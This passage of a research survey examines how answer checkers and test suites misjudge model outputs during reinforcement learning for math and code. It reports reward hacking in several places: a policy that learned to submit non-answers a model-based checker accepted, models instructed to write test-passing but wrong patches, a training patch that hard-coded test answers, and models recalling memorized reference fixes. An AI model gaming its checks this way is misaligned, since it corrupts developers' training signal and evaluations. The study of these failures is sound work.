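| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The string normalizer loses its lead because its earlier score left out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. Xin's version is fairer for judging software, but the last column is closer to what matters for training, because a correct rollout gets no reward whether the checker rejects it because of a bug or a documented limit. Pairing a checker with problems outside its scope therefore produces false negatives, even if the checker works as its developers intended.

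The bottom two rows show the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites. Readers of a paper therefore can't tell how strict the reward was from the library's name alone. Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36, when it was reading LaTeX and none when it was reading plain expressions. The cascade returned no verdict on any of them because its parser failed each time, although either its numeric or its symbolic step should have been able to judge them. The cascade was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of them. A training pipeline normally has to assign some reward anyway, and if it assigns zero, these correct answers become false negatives.

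Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. It accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction when a period or line break followed it. These are trivial errors of form, and Xin argues that fixing them requires basic string cleanup rather than better mathematical parsing. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94 percent of its own reference answers, and blamed difficulties in parsing LaTeX.

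However, the 93.0 percent figure depends on the mix of tests. Half of the equivalent rewrites, 15,704 of 31,266, changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2 percent of these and 37.5 percent of the rewrites of sets, but there were only 634 rewrites of sets. If the test had included equal numbers of both kinds, they would have caused about the same number of failures. Xin notes that real models do not produce the variants at equal rates, so the audit shows which forms a checker mishandles but not how often a policy would lose reward because of them.

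The most surprising result was a false positive. When the reference was a whole number below 10,000, all four checkers rejected every answer that was off by one, but from 10,000 upward the cascade accepted every one of them. This happens because the cascade has a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which allows an error of 0.9 at 9,000, exactly 1 at 10,000, and 100 at a million. The average false positive rate of 16 percent obscures this jump from zero to 100 percent.

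A checker that accepts any answer within a hundredth of a percent of the reference will accept off-by-one answers when the reference is above 10,000. In a counting problem, such an answer usually reflects a real mistake, such as including an endpoint twice, so whole numbers need an exact comparison. A fixed tolerance would cause errors on small numbers instead. If the checker always allowed an error of 0.0001, it would accept 0.00005 for a reference of 0.0001, which is wrong by half. The errors from a relative tolerance are systematic but hard for a policy to exploit, because its answer must already be very close to the reference.

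### Correct answers among the rejections

Xu and colleagues re-examined 226,000 rejected responses from a real 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, all of which contained a boxed answer. They used two language models as judges and counted a response as correct only if both judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5 percent, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the judges on one.

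The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejections, not a false-negative rate. To estimate that rate, one has to add back the correct responses that the checker accepted. The model had answered each of about 250,000 problems four times, which gives:

- Responses sampled: 250,000 × 4 = 1,000,000
- Responses accepted: 1,000,000 − 226,000 = 774,000
- Correct responses: 774,000 + 87,000 = 861,000
- False-negative rate: 87,000 / 861,000 = about 10 percent

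This assumes that nearly every response had a boxed answer, that the accepted ones were correct, and that the two judges found all the wrongly rejected ones. If a tenth of the responses had no box, the rate would be about 11 percent. If every response had a box but the judges had missed 20,000 correct ones, which is possible because both had to agree, it would be about 12 percent. With both changes, it would be about 14 percent. The hand review could not detect such misses because it covered only responses the judges had approved. But a strict reader would remove some of the 87,000, such as answers rounded more coarsely than the reference. A rate somewhat above 10 percent seems most reasonable.

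Researchers have nevertheless cited figures like 38.5 percent as false-negative rates. In an audit, Xin cites "reported false-negative rates near 38%" from earlier work and treats the audit's own rates as a lower bound on the false-negative rate.

Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The largest class involved ordinary language in either the reference or the response. For example, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd", or the reference was 1,3 and the model wrote "1 and 3". These resemble the wording errors of short-answer graders, except that here the reference is often the wordy one. The second largest class was formatting differences, such as a degree sign or "N =" in only one of the two answers. The third was differences in notation, such as an interval versus an inequality. The problems came from many sources,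 and more than half of the rejected answers to Chinese school problems were correct.

This ranking looks different from Xin's, in which whitespace ranks first. The two studies used different checkers, and Xin's rewrites start from the reference, so they mostly vary its layout. A model that solves the problem independently may use a different notation, or describe in a sentence what the reference gives as a list. Better handling of spaces would help with differences in layout but do little for differences in notation or wording.

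Reference answers can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues found three problems in their sample for which the judges had identified an incorrect reference. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that deliberately built a set of wrong labels from a model's own errors. Of these supposedly wrong answers, 16.4 percent were in fact correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

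### How the rate changes with models and problems

A checker's false-negative rate varies. Huang and colleagues measured three rule-based checkers on four sets of training problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which responses were correct. They compared 1,000 of these and similar labels with the judgments of two people and found close agreement. The table shows recall, the share of correct responses accepted, for answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

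| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly string matching | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math, which also parses formulas | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face's Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The paper's average recall of 86 percent for rule-based checkers thus matches the simplest of the three. The other two reject 7 or 8 percent of correct answers, compared with 14 percent for the simplest. Even these two do noticeably worse on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging set. On a collection of general science questions, recall fell to between 35 and 58 percent. Answers in physics or finance include units and words more often than answers to competition problems do.

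Recall also fell as the models that produced the answers got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92 percent on two reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and was higher on weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, which tend to have complicated answers that can take many forms, so the drop does not necessarily mean that they write less tidily. One question asked how many intersection points the diagonals of a polygon with n sides have. The reference answer was "n choose 4", and the checker rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is equal to it. A weaker model would have got the question wrong, so the checker could not have rejected a correct answer from it. As a policy improves during training, more of its correct answers may therefore come from the problems on which the checker is least reliable.

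The choice of checker can matter little when a small model mainly solves problems with short numerical answers, because the checker has few chances to go wrong. Xin's study of rollouts sampled eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of about 25,000 school and competition problems. Exact string matching accepted 24.7 percent of the responses, while the most flexible set of rules accepted 26.3 percent. Most of that difference came from normalizing spaces and LaTeX commands, which supports Xin's argument for tidying strings first.

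Human labels on 5,556 of these responses show where the remaining errors lie. The sample deliberately includes many responses on which the checkers disagreed, so the checkers do worse on it than they would on ordinary responses. Exact matching agreed with the human verdict on 75.9 percent of the sample, and adding normalization raised this to 89.5 percent. Normalization raised agreement from 72 to 95 percent for fractions and from 64 to 96 percent for intervals and ordered pairs, but agreement stayed at 60 percent for answers with a unit written in words. Numeric comparison got all of the answers with units right, but it could handle only about a third of the whole sample, and it did worse than exact matching on answers that ended in a period. Xin cautions that two annotators agreed on all 200 responses that both had labeled, which is unusual for judgments of this kind.

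### Wrong answers that rules accept

A test in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* suggests that the 99 percent precision Huang and colleagues measured for rules depends on the answers being fairly simple, though developers often treat it as a general property of rules. The researchers took problems from four existing collections and kept those whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They then sampled 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave opposite verdicts, with each accepting the answer in half of the cases. Human annotators agreed among themselves on 168 of the 200.

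Math-Verify matched the human verdict in 10 of the 168 cases, or 5.95 percent. The sample contains only cases where Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so o3 was right in the other 158. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, 88 of them wrongly. Such errors could occur when a parser reads only part of a long answer and that part matches the reference but the rest does not. The sample cannot show how common these errors are, because it leaves out the cases where the two checkers agreed. But they are easy enough to find that the precision measured on short answers should not be assumed to hold for matrices and piecewise functions.

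### Language models as checkers

A language model can recognize that 45° is π/4, or that "odd" means any odd number, without a hand-written rule. On the same 168 cases, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the annotators 95.2 percent of the time, and Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed 92.3 percent of the time. CompassVerifier-3B, a model trained specifically to check answers, agreed only 81.6 percent of the time, mainly because it rejected about a third of the equivalent answers.

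*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that specialized checkers were also strict on harder material. The benchmark contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences, with responses from a reasoning model and verdicts from human experts. In mathematics, the specialized checker xVerify-3B-Ia agreed with the experts on 81 percent of the responses but accepted only 57 percent of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, accepted 92 percent of the correct responses but agreed with the experts on only 78 percent overall, so most of its errors must have been wrong answers that it accepted.

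The contrast does not always hold. When the checkers were free to write out their reasoning before the verdict, the general-purpose Qwen3-14B had higher accuracy (85 percent) and recall (80 percent) in mathematics than xVerify-3B-Ia. Under the same change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's recall fell from 92 to 48 percent while its accuracy hardly moved, so it made more false negatives and fewer false positives. A setting as minor as the permitted output length can thus change which kind of error a model-based checker tends to make.

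A model-based checker can also have higher false-negative and false-positive rates than a rule-based one. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 problems from MATH in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent and no false positives, while a language model had a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent. Youden's J, which subtracts both rates from one, is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. These problems mostly have short answers that rules handle well, so the model had few wrongly rejected answers to recover and many chances to accept wrong ones. Reference bias, which Grabowski saw in models that read exams, may contribute to the false positives.

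Inconsistent verdicts cause trouble when a model-based checker helps create the reference answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* had no answer keys for its synthetic training problems, so it had GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem eight times and took the majority answer. It used the same model to decide which answers were equivalent and should be counted together. The model sometimes judged one answer equivalent to a second and the second equivalent to a third, but not the first to the third. The paper dropped equivalences that fitted poorly with the other verdicts and kept a reference answer only if at least five of the eight answers agreed. This removes contradictions, but a mistake that the model makes five times out of eight still becomes the reference answer.

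### When the policy finds the checker's weakness

All these measurements use a fixed set of responses. In training, the policy keeps changing its responses toward whatever earns more reward, so it can produce inputs that no fixed test contained. Huang and colleagues observed this with a checker they had trained. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts, which made it a better checker by the usual standards. On responses that Math-Verify had failed to accept, its recall rose from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent.

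The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, using the checker to review answers that Math-Verify rejected. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems to approximate the oracle reward. The training reward and the oracle reward moved together for about 450 steps. Then the training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward fell, and accuracy on separate tests collapsed. The policy had learned to submit text that contained no mathematical answer, which the checker accepted. Before the collapse, the best version of the policy averaged 55.6 percent on six benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 percent of a policy trained with rules alone.

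The two rewards also diverged on two other sets of training problems. On the general science questions, the divergence began after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. The policy's accuracy on a separate science test fell slightly, from 36.4 percent to 35.9 percent, whereas training with rules raised it to 41.4 percent.

This exploitable error has only a weak parallel in education. The student at Illinois who filled answers with keywords also tried to satisfy the grader without regard to meaning, but had no reliable way to tell what worked. A policy tries many variations on every problem, and training raises the probability of any that pass when others in the same group fail.

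To see how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of non-answer and tried them on a range of checkers, using 471 problems. Every model-based checker that reasons in text before its verdict accepted some of them, and one small mathematics model accepted a single type 78 percent of the time. Larger checkers tended to accept fewer, but not always. A general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2 percent on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12 percent. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model was also easy to fool, accepting more than 20 percent of several types, yet the policy trained with it never diverged from the oracle. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to discover how to fool the checker. If so, a clean training run may reflect the policy's weakness as much as the checker's reliability, and a stronger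 policy might exploit the same checker.

The xVerify checkers, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the non-answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text has more chances to influence the verdict when a checker writes out its reasoning. They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia as the second checker, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. However, the same checker accepted only 57 percent of the correct mathematics answers in Li and colleagues' benchmark. It resists exploitation, but it is also strict, and on difficult problems it brings back many of the false negatives that model-based checkers were meant to remove.

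## How test suites misjudge code

A mathematics checker compares one answer with one stored answer. Checking a program is harder because the program has to give the right output for every possible input, but a test suite can judge it on only a few. The tests can require too little, so that a wrong program passes, or too much, so that a correct one fails, and one suite can easily do both.

### A small example

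Suppose a task is to write a function that returns the values that appear more than once in a list of whole numbers. The test writer writes a solution, runs it on three lists and stores the outputs as the expected results. A policy then submits two programs. One sorts the list and returns the repeated values in ascending order. The other keeps a counter for each number from zero to the largest value in the list, and outputs a value when its counter reaches two.

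| Input | Expected output | Sorting program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 3, 2, 1] | [3, 1] | [1, 3] (fails) | [3, 1] |
| [5, 5, 5] | [5] | [5] | [5] |
| [1, 2] | [] | [] | [] |
| [3, −1], not in the suite | [] | [] | [−1] (wrong) |

The sorting program is correct, since the task doesn't mention order, but it fails because the suite compares the lists item by item. The counting program is wrong, but it passes because no test contains a negative number. In Python, position −1 means the last position in a list, so −1 and 3 share a counter in the bottom example, and the program reports a duplicate that isn't there. If four of eight rollouts contain the sorting program and the other four contain the counting program, the wrong rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1.

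A test with a negative number would catch the counting program. More tests would not help the sorting program, which will fail until the suite ignores order. A program normally earns the reward only if it passes every test, so an extra test can only remove false positives or add false negatives. In the cascades used for mathematics, an extra comparison does the opposite, removing false negatives or adding false positives.

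### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers first measured this problem in benchmarks. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. ChatGPT wrote some of the new inputs, a program varied them (for example, by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list), and the reference solutions supplied the expected outputs. The largest drops in success rates ranged from 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts the score allowed. In one case, ChatGPT had to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order, but the original tests missed the mistake. Errors in the reference solutions could also make the expected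 outputs wrong, and Gupta and Joshi report that 11 percent of HumanEval's reference solutions were incorrect.

Tests of larger programs have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to write a patch (a set of code changes) that fixes a reported problem in a real Python project. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these tasks and asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 percent, so the rate depends on the model as well as on the tests. Rajan counted any passing patch that behaved differently from the reference patch on some input, which could include a few legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the figures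 to 8.2 and 21.8 percent.

### A training experiment with leaky tests

Rajan's attackers had instructions to cheat, but a policy in training has none. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how ordinary gaps in a test suite affect training. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises for 400 steps. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in the leaky arm and the added tests in the hardened arm. Both arms used the same exercises, settings and five random seeds. Before collecting the results, Zhang preregistered the main question and the criteria for answering it.

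The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward. Zhang then used the extended tests to score both arms on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. The hardened arm was ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

The leaky arm's extra reward came from programs that failed the added tests. By the paper's counts, 49.97 percent of all rollouts in that arm passed both the original and the added tests, and another 8.82 percent passed only the original ones, so 58.79 percent earned the reward. In the hardened arm, 50.42 percent passed both sets and earned the reward.

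Failing an added test does not prove that a program is wrong, because the added tests have faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these disputed programs under written rules and found that 1,342, or 47.57 percent, were wrong. That is about 7 percent of all the programs that the leaky arm rewarded. Most of the others failed because of time limits, faulty tests, invalid inputs or debatable readings of the exercise. The 95 percent interval for the 47.57 percent figure is wide, from 36 to 61 percent, because many disputed programs came from the same few exercises. For two other small models, the shares were 45 and 63 percent.

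Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model before training and recorded how many of the passing ones failed the added tests. These counts predicted well which exercises would produce disputed programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Disputed programs made up about 15 percent of the rewarded ones at both the start and the end of training. When a correct program and a wrong one from the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update does not favor the wrong one. In about 12 percent of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was disputed and all the positive advantage went to them, but such groups did not become more common.

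In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the policy learned to submit non-answers that its model-based checker accepted. Such non-answers can work on many problems, while a gap in the tests for one exercise helps only with that exercise. This may be why the leaky tests did not cause a similar collapse.

The small scale of Zhang's experiment limits its conclusions. Both arms improved by only about 2 points over the untrained model on the 292 tasks, so there was little gain for leaky tests to reduce. The data are compatible with leaky tests causing a loss of up to 0.75 points, more than a third of that gain. Zhang also ran the two other models for 800 steps and found no growth in the groups that rewarded only disputed programs, although for one model the test was too weak to rule out growth. None of these runs used a model above 1.5 billion parameters or a task longer than a short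 exercise. A stronger policy on longer tasks would have more ways to get around its tests.

### Valid outputs and slow programs

Many programming-contest problems accept any output that meets a condition, such as any shortest route through a network. *CodeContests+* (2025), a collection of contest problems with generated tests, points out that each of these problems needs its own checking program, called a special judge. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.57 percent needed a special judge. Most of these had several valid outputs, and the rest required a numerical tolerance. On the problems that needed a special judge, exact comparison rejected 59.01 percent of the correct solutions.

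The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions failed exact comparison. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, the model scored 25.1 percent before training, 27.2 percent after training with exact comparison, and 33.2 percent after training with special judges written by a language model. These problems were an extreme case. In a training set of 26,000 problems, about a tenth of which needed special judges, the judges added only 1 to 2 points. In a trial on 27 hard problems, the judges rejected 4 to 10 percent of the correct programs and accepted 12 to 16 percent of the wrong ones, depending on which model had written the judges.

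Time limits can also cause correct programs to fail. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) took contest programs that had exceeded a time or memory limit and allowed them 100 times as long. Between 16 and 40 percent then passed the full suite. Whether rejecting them was an error depends on the task. Contest problems normally require efficient programs, so a slow one doesn't meet the requirements. The MBPP exercises don't require efficiency, yet some of the disputed programs in Zhang's audit were correct but too slow for the large inputs in the added tests.

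Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also trained separate policies with rewards that left out tests above a certain input size. Policies whose rewards included more of the large tests wrote fewer programs that ran out of time on hard problems. But more of their programs gave wrong answers or crashed, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

A grader can avoid cutting off correct programs by basing the time limit on the reference solution's running time. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times that long, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. The upper bound makes the limit stricter for slow problems. If the reference solution takes 20 seconds, a submission can take only 1.5 times as long.

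### Tests that require hidden details

SWE-bench tasks come from the history of public software projects. Someone reports a problem in a post called an issue, and a developer submits a change that fixes it, along with new tests. The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its patch must pass the new tests without breaking anything that worked before. Developers write these tests to check one particular change, so the tests can depend on details that another correct fix would not share.

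In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI warned that the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. To build the Verified version, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. This removed many unfair tests but left many in place. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

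| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which require behavior missing from the description | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

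In the `get_annotation` example, a patch that uses any other name fails with an import error before the tests can examine what it does.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside that group, so the overall share is at least 16 percent and probably somewhat higher.

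OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice when its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks because of problems such as unstated requirements and insufficient tests. Rajan attacked 100 of the revised tasks and still found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch.

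Training tasks have similar faults. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a training collection built much like SWE-bench. Two language models from different companies examined every assertion (a single condition that a test checks). If either model suspected that an assertion was unfair, they wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix on that point, and ran the tests on them. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 percent had a test that rejected a reasonable alternative. About half of these tasks tested behavior that the issue had not requested. Others required particular interfaces, exact text or an arbitrary design choice.

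Language models decided which alternatives were reasonable, so the 55 percent is partly a matter of judgment. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 tested something the task had left open. Repairing a task gives more direct evidence. One task's issue asked for a certain error but did not give the exact message that the test required. The model being trained failed all eight attempts at it, then succeeded in seven of eight after the researchers added a sentence giving the message.

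### Tests written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write extra tests that close gaps in a suite. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the wrong patches found in the audit, then ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the reference patch. Such a test would normally reject every other correct patch too. The ones Rajan examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument or an assertion of the opposite of the documented behavior.

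This high rate comes from 11 tasks and an older model. A later version of Rajan's procedure, which ran every test on both the reference and the wrong patch, produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public training set.

Running a new test on the reference patch catches this kind of bug, but a test that passes this check may still accept wrong patches. In the runs that used the check, a language model judged that certain tests would block a wrong patch. In 16 of the 42 judgments Rajan could verify, the test accepted the wrong patch too. The check also cannot find tests that require one of the reference's arbitrary choices. In the duplicates example, another test based on the author's solution would pass the check and still reject the sorting program. Wrenn and colleagues' classroom method handles this better because it keeps only tests that accept several deliberately different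 solutions.

When a reference solution gives a wrong output, any test that expects that output is wrong too. One MBPP exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution keeps overwriting its record of the longest run, so it returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. The expected outputs for the 102 added tests came from this program, and 48 of them are wrong. In Zhang's hardened arm, a correct solution to this exercise could never receive the reward.

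### What an unfair test rewards

A test that requires an unstated detail rewards the rollouts that happen to include it. One SWE-Gym task, from the Python data analysis library pandas, is to phase out a certain kind of input. The issue doesn't specify the wording of the warning to users, but a hidden test requires the exact wording of the original fix. In one group of eight rollouts, all eight added a warning. Two used the required wording and passed, while four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. This training run used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the two successes got an advantage of +0.75 and the other six got −0.25. Training therefore lowered the probability of four patches that met the issue's stated requirements.

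The policy cannot work out the warning's exact wording from the issue or the code. It can guess, perhaps by imitating other warnings in pandas, or reproduce wording memorized from the public version. OpenAI found evidence that models do use memorized material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a later release had probably introduced a parameter with that name. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the reference patch or the task description for at least some problems.

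Such tests give higher benchmark scores to models that have seen the solution and, in training, higher rewards to rollouts that recall it. The students at Illinois similarly memorized model answers, but a language model may have read the original solution before training on the task. Neither OpenAI nor Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured whether such rewards make a policy rely more on memory.

A model usually learns nothing from a test that no honest solution can pass, because every attempt in the group fails. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 SWE-Gym tasks, including 57 that had unfair tests and that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts. These 57 tasks accounted for 11.1 percent of the groups but only 0.9 percent of the groups with mixed rewards, so their main harm was wasted computation.

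The exceptions matter more, because a rollout that passes gets all the positive advantage in its group. One task was to make a function return its results in pages, but a test also required this of a second function not mentioned in the issue. Of 40 rollouts, 30 made the requested change and failed only that test. The only rollout that earned a reward had also changed the second function.

Doing extra work is fairly harmless, but some tests can be passed only in worse ways. If the expected output is wrong, as in the capital-letters exercise, a program can pass only by repeating the reference's mistake or by treating the test inputs as special cases. Models do write such special cases. Among the successful attempts that developers had used to train a published coding model, Rajan found a patch that recognized the tests' random numbers and returned stored answers. An honest solution could have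 passed those tests. When no honest solution can pass, training may reinforce only programs like this patch.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many tasks with unfair tests, but mostly ones that have little effect on training. Unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved accounted for 19.5 percent of mixed-reward groups in the original training set and 19.9 percent after the researchers replaced the never-solved tasks.

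Removing or repairing the unfair tasks worked better. After training on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, the model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on the revised SWE-Bench Pro than after training on the original tasks. Replacing only the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. These results are averages over three runs, and scores from individual runs with audited and original tasks overlapped on each benchmark. The audit also changed which difficult tasks the model could learn from, so the gain may not come entirely from removing misleading rewards.

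The researchers also found that at least 26 percent of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks were false positives. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample did not detectably change the model's scores. This agrees with Zhang's result on MBPP, although the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, which could have hidden an improvement.

### How the educational errors carry over

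Most of the grading errors known from education have a counterpart in mathematics, code or both. In code, entry errors occur before the tests run. For example, one of Rajan's own scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the existing code, then ran the tests anyway. The weaker matches are mostly due to differences in what the checkers examine. A mathematics checker checks only the final answer, while a test suite runs the program and does not assess how the code reads.

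| Error in education | Counterpart in mathematics checkers | Counterpart in test suites for code |
|---|---|---|
| Form error | Rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3 | Rejects the right values in a different order |
| Entry error | Extracts 36 from a response that ends in 12/36 | Applies only part of a patch |
| Wording error | Rejects "odd" when the reference answer is "Any odd number of participants" | No good match, because tests do not judge the wording of code |
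| Unstated requirement | Requires more precision than the question asks for | Requires a function name or warning text that the task never gives |
| Surface match | Ignores units and accepts "3 minutes" for "3 hours" | No good match, because code that merely looks right still has to run correctly |
| Thin testing | No good match; the nearest is a right answer reached by faulty reasoning | Never tries a negative number |
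| Reference bias | A model-based checker may read the reference answer into a wrong response | No good match, unless a language model judges the code |
| Faulty key | The reference answer is wrong or incomplete | The expected outputs come from a faulty reference solution |

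## Random errors, and which direction of error costs more

Wrong verdicts affect a policy differently depending on whether they follow a pattern. If an overloaded server kills one test run in ten, regardless of which program it is running, one in ten correct programs fails. This is a random error, meaning that its probability depends only on whether the response is actually right or wrong. A checker that rejects 0.5 whenever the reference answer is 1/2 makes a systematic error, which depends on a property of the problem or response and therefore recurs. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, such as the non-answers that got past Huang and colleagues' trained checker. Gupta and Joshi take the distinction between random and systematic errors from a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. They note that a policy can learn in training to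 provoke or avoid systematic errors, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn.

A wrong reference answer is a borderline case between random and systematic error. If the stored answer is 12 and the right answer is 15, the grader fails every rollout that ends in 15 and passes every rollout that ends in 12, each time the problem comes up. The error is systematic, but the policy has no general trick to learn from it because answering 12 earns no reward on other problems. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the policy can produce rollouts that match it. If no rollout ends in 12, the whole group is marked wrong and the policy learns nothing from it. If 12 is a mistake the policy often makes, training makes it more common.

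### How error rates set the direction of learning

Random errors are simple enough to analyze mathematically. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether such errors only slow learning or also change its final result. They analyzed how the policy learns a single problem during training with GRPO. Let w be the probability that the policy answers the problem wrongly, n the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate.

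1. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − n, and a wrong one earns f. The difference is 1 − n − f, which is Youden's J.
2. The average reward over all responses is m = 1 − n − Jw. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)).
3. GRPO subtracts m from each reward and divides by σ. This gives a correct response an average advantage of Jw/σ and a wrong one −J(1 − w)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
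4. The update shifts probability from one kind of response to the other in proportion to this gap. With a learning rate η, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

The factor w(1 − w) enters twice. It enters once because the policy learns from the contrast between right and wrong responses, which is small when nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong. It enters again because a language model computes its probabilities from internal scores, and a small change in a score barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

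The checker with invented counts in the first section had an n of 10 percent and an f of 2 percent, so J is 0.88. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the gap is about 1.77. With a perfect checker, the gap would be 2, the distance between the advantages of +1 and −1 in the earlier example.

Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and grading errors only slow the learning, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and the policy drifts without improving on average. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong responses more often than right ones, and the policy gets worse. A checker that rejects 70 percent of correct responses and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.1, so training would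 still improve the policy, but slowly.

### Why false negatives slow the last stage

Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps. The estimate is about right for a problem the policy solves half the time, but near the end of learning, σ matters as much as J.

With a perfect checker, a policy that is almost always right rarely gets a reward of zero, and each zero marks a real mistake. The rewards hardly vary, so their standard deviation σ is small, and dividing by it gives the mistake a large negative advantage. If the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of correct responses, zeros remain common and most of them fall on correct responses. σ then stops shrinking as the policy improves, so real mistakes no longer get such a large negative advantage.

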